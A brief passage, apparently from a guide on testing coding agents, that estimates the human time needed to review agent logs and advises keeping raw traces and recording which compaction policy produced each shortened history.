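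If each log takes half an hour, reviewing 300 logs takes 150 hours, more human time than any of the other three tests. The test also depends on good records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to keep the raw trace and record which compaction policy produced each shortened history. Without that record, reviewers can't tell whether a clean sample came from the current summarizer or an earlier version.
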